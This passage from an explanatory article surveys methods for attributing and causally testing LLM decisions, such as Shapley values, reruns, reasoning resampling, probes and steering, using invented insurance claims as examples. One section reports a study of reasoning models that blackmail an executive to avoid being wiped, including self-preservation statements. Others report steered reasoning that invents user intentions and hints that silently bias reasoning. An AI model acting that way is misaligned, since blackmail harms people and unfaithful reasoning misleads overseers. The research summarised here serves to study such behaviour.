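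The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5, acting as a judge without access to the outcomes, marked where each trace violated any of six rubrics, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping track of the current state. On the airline tasks, it marked state-tracking errors in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

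These figures have several weaknesses. They fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. Even on the more favourable counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and correcting for six rubrics would require 0.008 or lower. The pattern didn't appear on AssistantBench, but only two runs succeeded there, so hardly any pattern could have. A judge model produced all the labels, which Chaduvula and colleagues admit introduces subjectivity. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, possibly because the judge flagged minor mistakes that the agent could recover from.

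They then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and computed Shapley values. The most influential flags were alignment with the user's intent (0.47), state tracking (0.42) and correct tool use (0.41). The Shapley values are a reasonable summary of the 50 runs, but they couldn't locate the fault in any one of them. The flags don't record when something went wrong, so two runs that lost track of different bookings at different steps can get identical explanations. On the counts above, nine of the 19 failed runs had no state-tracking error, and six runs succeeded despite having one. The values also explain the regression's prediction, not the agent's behaviour.

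Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that diagnosis requires going back to the trace. That seems right, although they report the stability of feature rankings only for the job advertisements, so the experiment doesn't show that rankings are stable for static tasks and unstable for agents. The insurer can use a ranking to tell a manager that missing documents go with low confidence, but not to tell a customer what happened to her claim.

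### Attributing the uncertainty itself

So far we have used Shapley values to explain a prediction of low confidence, but we can also apply them directly to the entropy of the choice. Watson and colleagues give an example with an outcome Y whose average depends only on X and whose spread depends only on Z. Ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit and Z none, although Z determines how uncertain the prediction is. They therefore replace the prediction in v(S) with the entropy of Y given the known features.

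Suppose the outcome call pays the same half of the complete claims in every run and refers the other half. It pays each incomplete claim in half of its runs. The payment rate is 50% in both groups, but the average entropy is 0 bits for complete claims and 1 bit for incomplete ones.

The result again depends on how v is defined. If v were the pooled entropy, the missing document would get no credit, because the pooled entropy of the complete claims is also 1 bit. Watson and colleagues define both a pooled and an averaged version, and the averaged version is the useful one here. They also describe a test of whether a feature's contributions are concentrated around zero, with a controlled rate of false alarms.

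Both versions treat the outcome as a single quantity, while a workflow makes several connected choices. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend the averaged version to ordered sequences of outputs. They prove that a feature's contribution to the joint uncertainty equals the sum of its contributions at each step, given the steps before. For the claims workflow this would read

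φ(label and outcome) = φ(label) + φ(outcome, given the label).

An engineer could then see whether language makes the type call uncertain or adds uncertainty at the outcome call. The method fits the problem of inherited variation unusually well, although Koenen and colleagues tested it on forecasting models, not on workflows. An insurer would also have to decide how to handle claims that never reach the outcome call.

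These methods need a table of features. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, work on the text of a single input. Their method, ShaQ, uses models in four roles:

1. One marks the ambiguous phrases in the input.
2. Another writes possible clarifications of each phrase.
3. A third answers the question several times under every combination of clarifications.
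4. The last groups the answers by meaning.

The value of a set of phrases is the average drop in entropy when those phrases are clarified, and Shapley values divide the total drop among the individual phrases.

A simplified version of the bicycle claim shows why Shapley values are better than testing each phrase separately. The "3 May" on the customer's form might be the date of the theft or the day he last saw the bicycle. The "4 May" in the police report might be the date of the theft or of the report. Suppose the readings are independent and equally likely, and that the model refers the claim only if both are dates of the theft, and pays it otherwise. It then refers the claim in a quarter of cases, so the entropy of the decision is 0.811 bits. Clarifying one date lowers this to 0.5 bits on average, a reduction of 0.311, and clarifying the other removes the remaining 0.5. The usual leave-one-out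 test measures only the last step, so it assigns 0.5 bits to each date, and the total of 1 bit exceeds the original 0.811. The Shapley value of each date is ½ (0.311 + 0.5) = 0.406 bits, and the two add up to 0.811.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the total could distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous inputs. On AmbiEnt, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, ShaQ reached an AUROC of 0.78, while the best rival scored 0.59 and leave-one-out 0.49. On AmbigQA, which consists of questions, ShaQ scored 0.66 against 0.61, but this lead depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini answering and grouping, an older method that scores only the whole input did slightly better than ShaQ (0.65 against 0.64).

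These scores don't measure whether ShaQ identifies the right phrase, and the evidence for that is weaker. In a simulation, a model acting as the user rewrote questions with the help of ShaQ's scores. It changed 5.5 words on average and lowered the entropy by 0.039, compared with 6.5 words and 0.033 for the best alternative. The method also takes a lot of computation, because five ambiguous phrases with three readings each produce 243 combinations. An insurer could reserve it for low-confidence claims, where its output is at least easy to act on. For the bicycle claim, someone would ask the customer whether 4 May was the date of the theft or of his visit to the police.

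## How can one test what caused the choice?

A feature's association with low confidence does not show that it affects the choice. To check, an engineer uses a counterfactual test, changing only that feature and running the model again. The test works on the input, the reasoning text and, with more assumptions, a single past run.

### Changing one field

In the invented bicycle claim, the customer's form dates the theft to 3 May, the police report dates it to 4 May, and the outcome call results in payment in about 70% of runs. Suppose the engineer suspects that the size of the gap between the dates matters. She changes the theft date in the police report to 6 May in a copy of the stored input, then runs the outcome call 50 times on each version. The original results in payment 35 times and the copy 20 times.

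difference = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30
standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.095
95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.11 to 0.49.

The wider gap almost certainly makes payment less likely, but the effect could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take 200 runs per version.

The result also applies only to the alternative she chose. A three-day gap leads to fewer payments than a one-day gap, but that doesn't show that the one-day gap causes the referrals in the original. To test that, she needs a copy in which both documents give 3 May.

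Changing one field cleanly is hard because other text in the input may conflict with the new value. If the officer also wrote "reported the morning after the theft", the altered report contradicts itself, and the model may refer the claim because of the contradiction the change introduced. Someone should read every altered input through before running it.

The result also depends on where the rerun starts. In the kitchen claim, the plumber's remark about old staining can affect both the type call and the outcome call. If the engineer deletes the remark only from the outcome call's saved input, clause 4.2 stays in place and she measures the remark's direct effect on the outcome. If she deletes it from the original note and reruns everything, she measures the total effect, which includes any change in the label and therefore in the clause. Both measurements are legitimate, but they can differ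 a lot.

### Removing parts of the context

Nobody has yet tested whether the staining led the model to refuse the kitchen claim. Suppose the engineer runs the outcome call 100 times on each of four versions of its saved input.

| Claims history | Remark about staining | Refusals in 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90 |
| Present | Removed | 85 |
| Removed | Present | 40 |
| Removed | Removed | 10 |

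The usual leave-one-out test, which removes one item at a time, gives the history an effect of 50 points and the remark an effect of 5. The last row shows that the remark has a larger effect when the history is absent, raising refusals from 10 to 40. From the first three rows alone, she would conclude that the staining hardly mattered. The two items partly substitute for each other, so when only one is removed, the other still causes some of the same refusals. Their separate effects therefore add up to only 55 points, while removing both lowers refusals by 80.

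In the extreme case, either of two documents is enough to cause a refusal. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero even though they are the only reasons for the choice. Shapley values avoid this problem, and for the four versions in the table they give the history 62.5 points and the remark 17.5. But calculating them requires testing every combination of items, and ten items have 1,024.

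*ContextCite* (2024) samples the combinations instead. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sets out the recipe:

1. Split the context into items, and make many copies in which each item stays or goes at random with equal probability.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would write the response it originally wrote.
3. Fit a linear model to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ w₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ,

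where vᵢ is 1 if the copy contains item i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the item's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. Since a response usually depends on only a few items, the number of copies can be smaller than the number of items.

Without the LASSO penalty, the fit to the refusal shares in the table gives the history a weight of 3.3 and the remark a weight of 1.1. The fit picks up the remark's effect because half of the copies lack the history. It still has no term for items that can substitute for each other, and its predictions miss the actual shares by up to 8 points.

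If the model reasons before it answers, the engineer has to either let it write new reasoning in step 2 or score the recorded reasoning along with the word "refuse". If she keeps the recorded reasoning and scores only "refuse", she will miss most of the history's effect.

Agents add the problem that their context grows step by step. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one component at a time and record how much each component raises the log probability of the action a that the agent took:

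gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

In the motivating example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. Failure analysis would not have covered this run because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

Within the highest-scoring components, Qian and colleagues score each sentence by adding two numbers. The first is the drop in log probability when the sentence is removed, and the second compares the sentence alone with the full context. The second number helps with redundant evidence, because a sentence that is enough on its own scores well even if removing it changes nothing. The component score doesn't correct for redundancy, so it depends on the order of the evidence. The plumber's remark raises refusals from 10% to 40% if it comes before the claims history,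 a gain of 1.39 in log probability, but only from 85% to 90% if it comes after, a gain of 0.06. The evidence for the method is also fairly limited, since they tested it on eight runs they had constructed for the purpose.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one action can contain several choices. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the policy and the customer's confirmation explain the choice of tool, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. Their method therefore takes a question as well as an action. Without querying the agent's own model, it uses small open models to rank the earlier steps by how strongly each affects a contrast between the action and an alternative, and by how well each matches the question.

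On a benchmark of auditing questions, a version of the method that combined three small models found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model. The human-checked labels identify where information such as a booking number came from in the visible history. Liu and colleagues say they do not attribute causes inside the acting model. An insurer could use the method to decide which items to remove first, but would still have to rerun the workflow without them.

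### Resampling from a sentence

Removing context shows what the model depended on in its input, but not what its own reasoning contributed. To test the reasoning, one can delete a sentence from it and ask for the answer straight away, as Lanham and colleagues did when they cut reasoning off early. But a sentence may affect the answer through what the model would have written next, and this test misses that effect.

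Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue instead. They measure what they call the counterfactual importance of a sentence S in three steps:

1. Go back to the point just before S and let the model write on to an answer 100 times. Do the same from the point just after S.
2. From the first set, keep only the texts in which a sentence with a different meaning took the place of S. Software judges this by turning sentences into vectors and comparing them.
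3. Compare the spread of answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P(b) for the share of branch b when a different sentence replaces S, and Q(b) for its share when S is present,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_b P(b) log₂ [P(b) / Q(b)].

It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It doesn't show the direction of the change, so a sentence that leads to refusals and one that prevents them can score the same. It is infinite if some branch appears in P but never in Q, so programs usually add a small amount to every count.

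Suppose the first sentence of the recorded reasoning for the kitchen refusal is that, given the staining, clause 4.2 is the first thing to check. The second is that such staining takes months to form. The long-run shares in the table are invented.

| Sentence | Refuse / refer / pay with it | With a different sentence | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: check clause 4.2 | 92% / 6% / 2% | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.92 bits |
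| Second: staining takes months | 93% / 5% / 2% | 90% / 7% / 3% | 0.01 bits |

Deciding what to check largely determines the outcome, and the statement about staining has almost no effect. A real test of the second sentence would find no effect, because two samples of 100 runs drawn from identical shares differ by about 0.03 bits on average by chance.

The first sentence has a different problem, because testing a sentence that the model nearly always writes takes many samples. The model refuses 90% of the time overall, so only about 5% of its openings can differ in meaning from this one. A hundred continuations would yield about five usable texts, and she would need roughly 1,000 to get 50.

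Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect reasoning text for each. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt, including those where the model turned back from an earlier step, affected the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately, the calculations appeared to matter most. Both results can be true because the answer may depend on a calculation that follows almost inevitably from the plan.

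### Sentences that come back

If the model replaces the sentence about staining, it may well mention the staining two sentences later, because the plumber's note is still in its input. The test then compares two texts that both contain the idea, so the idea seems unimportant.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how hard it is to remove an idea. They resample the text from the sentence onward and search the new text for anything similar. If they find a match, they resample from there, and they repeat this until no match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. Their stricter measure of importance uses the same KL formula but keeps only texts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears at that point or later.

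The researchers applied both measures to a test scenario in which a company's AI assistant reads emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 continuations at every sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

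Many of the texts contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like a motive. These statements had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. On the ordinary measure, all sentence types looked about equally important.

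The high score for planning partly results from how the stricter measure is defined, because a text that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone from that point on is unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, and inserting sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so testing whether the threat caused the blackmail would require removing it from the emails. The kitchen claim needs the same two tests, because the model's sentence about staining might have no effect even if the remark in the plumber's note does.

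### Writing sentences in

One can also insert a sentence instead of removing one. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options to see whether these would stop the blackmail. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the rest, they had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and picked those with the intended meaning.

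The first three kinds of sentence barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. Handwritten sentences often read like interruptions, and the model ignored them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of resampling. A model is more likely to write "But is that ethical?" when it is already close to changing course, so the points where resampling produces a usable sentence may be those where the model is easiest to sway. The pattern also didn't fully hold in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones (64.7% against 55.1%). Still, an engineer who types "Perhaps I should refer this claim" into the reasoning and sees no change has only weak evidence that doubt doesn't affect the choice.

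Resampling can also locate an influence that the reasoning never mentions. For each of 40 multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues took a reasoning text that was influenced by a professor's hint but didn't mention it. They copied the text's first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted texts also used the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often.

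They describe this as nudged reasoning. The hint can bias many small choices, about which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, without any sentence in the text being a lie. The engineer could test the claims history the same way, by copying the recorded reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the history and noting where the refusal rate rises from 40% towards 90%.

### The résumé study

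The last experiment in *Thought Branches* is the closest to a business workflow. Qwen3-8B read a short job description for a mid-level IT post and one applicant's résumé, and decided whether to offer an interview. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the applicant's name and email address. The names were stereotypical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

Resampling can only work where the answer varies. The researchers ran every prompt 100 times and chose eight with mixed results, on which the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. For each résumé and name, it then wrote 500 reasoning texts. From every sentence in every text, the researchers resampled just once. A single continuation reveals almost nothing about one sentence, so they replaced names and pronouns with neutral ones, sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning, and averaged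 over each cluster C:

effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ P(yes | s₁ … sᵢ) − P(yes | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ].

This is the change in the share of interviews from just before a sentence to just after it. The table shows some of the strongest effects they list.

| Sentence | Change in "yes", points | Résumés where listed |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" and close variants | +1.2 to +7.5 | 8 |
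| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" | −5.9 | 1 |
| "He's a Managing Member and CTO" | −3.4 | 1 |
| "So maybe he's too senior" | −2.7 | 1 |
| "So maybe he's overqualified" | +1.0 to +1.3 | 4 |
| "The candidate is John Smith" | −2.6 to +1.5 | 5 |

The sentence with the most consistent effect tells the model that it is deciding only whether to offer an interview, not a job, so its standards can be lower. It raised the interview rate for all eight résumés. An employer could use this result by stating the standard in the prompt. The penalty for being bilingual is odder, and the researchers suggest that mentioning anything unrelated to the job hurts an applicant.

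The smaller effects are not very reliable. "The candidate is John Smith" uses a neutral replacement name and should have no effect, but its listed effect reaches −2.6 points. With one continuation on each side, the estimate for a cluster of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The researchers also write that calling an applicant overqualified encouraged a "no". That fits the result for "too senior", but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the rate wherever it is listed. Perhaps the model tends to follow "maybe" with a reason to interview the applicant anyway.

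Correlation would not have shown what caused the choice here. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" occurs with a refusal 99% of the time, but it has very little effect because the earlier text has already determined the outcome.

The names affected the result by changing which sentences the model wrote. The researchers found that sentences favouring an interview were somewhat more common with Black female names than with White male names (r = 0.25, p = 0.004). The correlation is weak, and some individual sentences did not follow it. For example, the damaging sentence about being bilingual was more common with the Black female name on that résumé.

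A regression then estimated that the sentences mediated an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups, with significant results for five of the eight résumés. The regression used no resampling, so the sentences might partly reflect a decision the model was already moving towards. It also used 16 clusters per résumé instead of the stated 32, without explanation.

An insurer could use almost the same design. It would take one claim, vary the customer's name or claims history, collect several hundred reasoning texts for each version, and look for sentences that both affect the outcome and appear more often in one version. This could show how the claims history makes refusal more likely even when it is not part of the stated reason. The method would not work on the limit rule, or on any claim that the model always decides the same way.

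### Would this run have gone otherwise?

All these tests give shares. The kitchen customer might ask something narrower, namely whether her own refusal would have happened without the claims history.

Refusals occurred in 90 of 100 runs with the history and 40 of 100 without it. At least 50 of the 90 refusals therefore depended on the history, because at most 40 would have happened without it. At most 60 depended on it, because only 60 runs in 100 avoid refusal without the history. The chance that her refusal depended on the history is therefore between 56% and 67%.

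To go further, one has to rerun her case with the same luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe how. Their program gives every possible token t a random number U_t at each position and picks

token = the t with the largest log p_t + U_t.

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the model picks each token with exactly its probability p_t, as usual. The program saves the state of the random number generator at every position. In the rerun, the changed input gives new probabilities, but the random numbers stay the same, so the result is a single definite text.

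Reusing the seed is not enough to give each position the same random draw as in the original run. When the rerun starts partway through a text, the generator's first draw goes to a different position than it did originally, and so do the draws after it.

In one demonstration, researchers had models invent people for a census, then asked what income each person would have had if they were the other sex. For one model, the invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the groups showed no difference. But for most people, switching from male to female lowered their income or left it unchanged, and switching from female to male raised it or left it unchanged.

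The method depends on an assumption that no experiment on the outputs can check. Many sampling procedures produce the same probabilities but different answers to "what if?" Suppose a simpler program draws a number between 0 and 1 for the kitchen claim and gets 0.7. One version refuses if the draw is below the probability of refusal, and another refuses if it is above one minus that probability. With the history, the probability is 0.9 and both versions refuse. Without it, the probability is 0.4, so the first version does not refuse, because 0.7 is above 0.4, but the second does, because 0.7 is above 0.6. Over many runs, both versions refuse at the same rate under each condition, so rerunning them cannot tell them apart.

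Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel rule because it is stable: the original token changes only if its probability falls relative to another token's. For a single choice between refusing and not refusing, the rule gives 56%, the lower end of the range. They acknowledge that stability suits some applications better than others, and that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee of stability.

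In longer texts, the rerun may also contain an extra word, and every later word is then chosen using a random number that the original run used for a different word. The random numbers are still the same, but it is less clear that reusing them holds chance constant.

The insurer's record of the kitchen refusal is marked "no seed", so nobody can recover the random numbers used to generate it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to sample from the random numbers that could have produced the recorded text. This gives a range of possible reruns instead of one. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which hosted services often withhold.

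Agents also choose from options whose labels change meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. A method that favours the original token would tend to pick 2 again in the second scene, making a cautious player seem reckless. The claims workflow could have the same fault if it labelled its branches A, B and C and reassigned the letters whenever a fraud check removed "pay".

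One solution holds the meaning of the action steady, for example "cautious" or "refuse", instead of the token. In a test on short biographies, researchers altered a model to write about women instead of men and estimated what it would otherwise have written. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with this method and 40% with the token method. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works on closed models, although the models tested were small and old. But someone has to define the meanings, and the result describes a group of runs with the same meaning more than any particular run.

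For the kitchen claim, the insurer can honestly say that the refusal more likely than not depended on the claims history, but not that it certainly did.

### What the tests cost

The table assumes an outcome call with ten items in its context and four sentences of reasoning. In a scoring pass, the model computes the probability of a given text without generating any, which uses much less compute than a full call.

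| Test | Work for one claim |
|---|---|
| One field, two versions, 50 runs each | 100 calls |
| Each of ten items removed in turn, 50 runs per version | 550 calls |
| All combinations of ten items, 50 runs each | 51,200 calls |
| Random removals, as in ContextCite | 64 scoring passes, the number Liu and colleagues used |
| Resampling around each of four sentences, 100 times | About 500 continuations |
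| Rerun with stored random draws | 1 call |

Resampling long reasoning takes a lot of computation. The mathematics texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so a full analysis of one takes about 14,500 continuations. The résumé study had 16,000 reasoning texts before any resampling. An insurer would reserve resampling for a disputed refusal or a pattern across many claims.

Some tests are impossible because the engineer lacks the data they need. Stored lookups keep a rerun from touching live systems, but they only cover what the original run requested. If the changed input leads the documents call to request photographs that the customer never sent, someone has to invent them or stop the rerun there. If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the engineer can't resample from a given sentence because she has no original text to continue from. She can still change the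 input and rerun the whole call.

A third problem is that removing an item can create an input that the model would never normally receive. If the heading "Claims history" stays with nothing under it, the model may treat the gap as a failed lookup and refer the claim. Writing "no earlier claims" under the heading looks more natural, but it tests how the model treats a customer with a clean history rather than one whose history is unknown. An auditor who suspects that earlier claims count against customers should test the clean history.

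### Cheaper methods

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that doesn't generate new text. AttriCoT splits the input and the reasoning into units such as sentences, then removes one unit at a time and measures how much less likely each later unit, as originally written, becomes. One scoring pass covers all later units, so the number of passes equals the number of units, about 15 for the outcome call in the table. A linear model then gives a score for each pair of earlier and later units.

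The scores map how earlier text affects later steps in the reasoning. They could show, for instance, that the claims history makes the opening sentence about clause 4.2 more likely, and that this sentence makes "refuse" more likely. A test of the final word alone would miss the effect of the claims history on the opening sentence.

To check the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. Across four open models and five sets of problems, AttriCoT nearly always did best among methods that need similar compute. The closest competing method, from *Thought Anchors*, hides sentences from the model. On school mathematics, AttriCoT beat the stronger version of that method by between 3% and 19%. The check probably favors AttriCoT, because it closely resembles what AttriCoT computes. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT's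 scores with resampling.

AttriCoT can miss redundant evidence too, because by default it removes one unit at a time. Removing random pairs as well doubled the computation but improved the results only slightly. More fundamentally, AttriCoT keeps the recorded text fixed, so it can show that the history made this particular reasoning more likely, but not what the model would have written or chosen instead. It also needs the model's probabilities for text that the engineer supplies, which many closed services don't return.

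Another way to save money is to predict the outcome of reruns. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to estimate how much shortening each tool's output will hurt an agent later on. The paper checks these estimates by replaying the agent from saved states, once with the chosen settings and once with one tool's output kept in full, using three matching seeds for each pair. The predictions had the right direction in 84% of cases and a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured effects. That is accurate enough for choosing which items to test, but not for replacing the tests.

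The insurer could combine these methods by using the scores, which take little compute, to narrow ten items to two or three likely causes, then using a few hundred reruns to test those separately and together. For the kitchen claim, it should include the claims history among the items it tests even if its score is low, because an improper influence would matter whatever its rank.

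## What can be read from inside the model?

Reruns show how the branch changes when the text changes, but not what the model computed in between. An engineer who has the model's weights can look at that computation directly. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a small model such as Qwen3.5-4B, each vector holds 2,560 numbers.

The workflow doesn't have to log these vectors. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the engineer can recompute them all by running the model once on the stored context and reasoning. This requires the complete reasoning text and the exact model version.

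### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict something from a model's activations. Here, it is fitted to past decisions and predicts the branch from the activation vector at a chosen layer and token.

Suppose the insurer fits a probe to the activations at the last token before the outcome call's reasoning begins, and the probe predicts refusals with an AUROC of 0.95. The model may have already settled on refusal by then, but the activations also encode the label "gradual damage", which is in the prompt and often goes with refusal, so the probe may be detecting the label instead. If a regression on the label alone reaches 0.93, the probe gives very little evidence of an early decision.

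Even a probe that beats this baseline shows only that the information is present. As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes, probes test whether hidden states represent something, regardless of whether the model uses it. The customer's language could be readable from the activations and still have no effect on the branch. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) accordingly fits separate probes for whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one.

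Steering tests use. The engineer averages the activations of past refusals, subtracts the average for other outcomes, and adds the resulting direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If refusals become more common, the direction affects the choice. She also needs a control with an unrelated direction of similar size, because any large push can disrupt the model and change its answers.

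### Choices that are predictable before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of whether to call a tool, which workflows often leave to a model. They ran two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them.

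They then steered 100 held-out examples in each direction. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the highest strength.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices. So the tool-call direction affects behaviour, though it left most of GLM's choices on When2Call unchanged.

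The model's reasoning adapted to the steering. In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it reasons that the user may want to hear the song, concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and calls the tool. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's induced tool calls on When2Call, and they classified 53 of those as having reasoning that invented facts, settings or user intentions. The judging was not blind to which response was steered, which may have inflated that count. Still, someone who read only the trace would find a reason for the call and no sign that steering had caused it.

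The other strong result is from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probes performed best on the kinds of question where reasoning helped least, as the figures for Gemma 2 9B show.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
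| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

For the other four models, the AUROC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78. Steering along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than steering along random directions of the same length. Random directions also flipped many answers, approaching 50% at high strength, as one would expect if the model were just guessing between yes and no. In a reasoning model, both kinds of steering rarely flipped the answer.

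### An early leaning can change

These results make it risky to treat written reasoning as the cause of a choice, especially for a task as simple as the kitchen claim. But neither steering experiment shows that the early state determines the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied steering only after the prompt. In both experiments, steering could have changed the choice by changing the reasoning text. A sharper test would steer only the last token before the reasoning.

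One result suggests that part of the push's effect came through the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push induced a tool call in 29% of Qwen's When2Call examples, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. The two rates would probably be closer if the choice had been final before the reasoning, though the model also received the push at more tokens when it reasoned.

Early leanings also change without any steering. The forecast made before the reasoning agreed with the one made at its end in just over 80% of cases and changed in the rest. Contrary reasoning can override an early answer too. Probes had predicted models' answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, but when researchers replaced the reasoning with an incorrect argument, more than half of those answers flipped in every model.

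Sampling also limits what a probe can predict. Before the model samples its first word, every rerun of the same input has the same activations, apart from rounding differences. In the invented bicycle claim, where the outcome call pays in about 70% of runs, a probe at that point can at best predict a 70% chance of payment. It can't tell which runs will pay and which will refer, because that difference arises later, in the reasoning.

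A different problem with probes within the reasoning is that they can detect the answer the model is about to mention rather than the one it will finally give. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, in runs that ended correctly. A probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), but a second probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Similarly, if the outcome call is about to write "one could refuse, but", a probe's output could easily reflect the upcoming word "refuse" rather than the decision.

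The pattern did not hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and type of probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, found that the decision formed late in the reasoning. It also warns that activations from the end of the reasoning may simply contain what the model has just written, so a match with the stated reason doesn't show that the reason existed before the model wrote it.

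Engineers should therefore fit probes at several points in their own workflow. If the probes predict the branch poorly early on but well later, the written reasoning probably matters more.

### Attribution graphs

A probe predicts the branch but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, attempt to map the steps that led to one token:

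1. Train a replacement for part of the model. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a second part, the MLP, which transforms the information at each token. The replacement does the MLPs' work with up to 30 million features. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as sports.
2. Fit the replacement to a single prompt. Error terms make up the difference between its results and the original model's, and the attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.
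3. Draw an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects. The strength of the edge is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is how active s is and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

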